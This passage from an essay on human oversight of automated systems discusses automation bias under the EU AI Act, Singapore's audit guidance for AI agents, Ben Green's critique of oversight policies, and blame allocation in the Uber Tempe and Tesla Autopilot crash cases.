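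Article 14 is weakest on automation bias. It requires providers to enable supervisors to "remain aware" of the bias, but awareness offers limited protection, as the trained doctors in the Pakistani ChatGPT trial showed. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be difficult to enforce. It is much harder for an inspector to establish whether a tired radiologist was aware of her own bias than to check that a manual contains a warning.

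Article 14 sets no maximum rate of missed errors and does not require anyone to test supervisors with planted errors. This is understandable in a law that covers uses as different as recruitment and medical devices, and technical standards may add such requirements. Until they do, a provider could meet much of the article's wording with a good manual, a clear display and a stop button, without showing that supervisors catch the system's errors.

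### Singapore asks for audits

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works in its framework for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps, such as editing a database or making a payment. IMDA accepts that continuous supervision of every agent is impractical at scale. It recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions and automated monitoring for the rest.

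Auditors can track how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. IMDA notes that a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and that a short response time may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue. It also suggests looking for people whose decisions differ a lot from their colleagues'.

These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If a system is wrong once in 200 outputs, a perfect supervisor would override about three outputs in 600, and there is a 5% chance that she would override none because no errors occurred. Someone who rejected one output in 200 at random would have the same override rate on average but catch almost no errors. The rates are useful for deciding whom to test, but planted errors are better for identifying who is missing mistakes.

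IMDA also suggests that an organisation may require a written reason before someone approves or rejects a high-risk action. Requiring a reason for both is sensible, because a reviewer then can't avoid writing one by approving.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and objected to the policies themselves. Some restrict decisions made solely by algorithms, some require that officials keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

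Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and do not reliably improve the algorithm's decisions. The policies also give a false sense of security. A government agency can adopt an algorithm that would be unacceptable by itself, because a human supposedly oversees it. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official who failed to correct it.

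He proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The experiments on automation bias support Green's claim about people's limits, but his argument is stronger against untested oversight than against oversight in general. A supervisor who catches 28 of 30 planted errors is doing something useful. Much of Green's evidence also concerns officials deciding individual cases with an algorithm's advice, so it is less relevant to a safety officer who tracks errors over months or an engineer who can withdraw a faulty update. Removing the human would also leave nobody to handle failures that people usually handle well, such as the loss of airspeed readings that 13 other Airbus crews survived.

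In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and suggests institutional safeguards such as limited terms, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. These would make it harder for one careless official to approve everything, though several people can share the same bias.

Courts can refuse to treat nominal human oversight as a safeguard. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, makes an automated decision under data protection law when it calculates a score that a bank "draws strongly" on. SCHUFA had argued that only the banks made decisions, since they chose whom to lend to. Under the ruling, having a bank employee who routinely follows the score doesn't exempt the process from the rules on automated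 decisions. This closes one of the loopholes that worry Green, at least for personal data in the EU.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system's accident can similarly absorb the blame for something they had little power to control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them.

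Sometimes, though, the nearest human deserves much of the blame. The operator in the Tempe crash was streaming a television show when she should have been watching the road. Elish's idea is most useful for asking how much control a person had. A supervisor who had the information and time to act but ignored her duties shares responsibility with whoever designed the job badly.

The NTSB criticised Uber and the state of Arizona as well as the operator over the Tempe crash. The operator's conduct was a good reason to prosecute her, but she was the only one to face criminal charges. Uber settled privately with members of the victim's family soon after the crash, and in March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The following year a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July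 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

A civil case against Tesla ended differently. In 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman and seriously injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to him and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

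The jury put most of the blame on the driver but did not accept that his mistake excused the manufacturer. This is only one verdict, and another jury might divide the blame differently, but it shows that a company cannot count on escaping liability by making the driver responsible for supervision.

Test results could become important evidence in such cases. If a company plants errors to test its supervisors, finds that they miss 30% of them and changes nothing, it will struggle to blame the next supervisor who misses one. This gives companies a reason to avoid testing. Regulators and insurers could remove that incentive by requiring the tests and asking to see the results.
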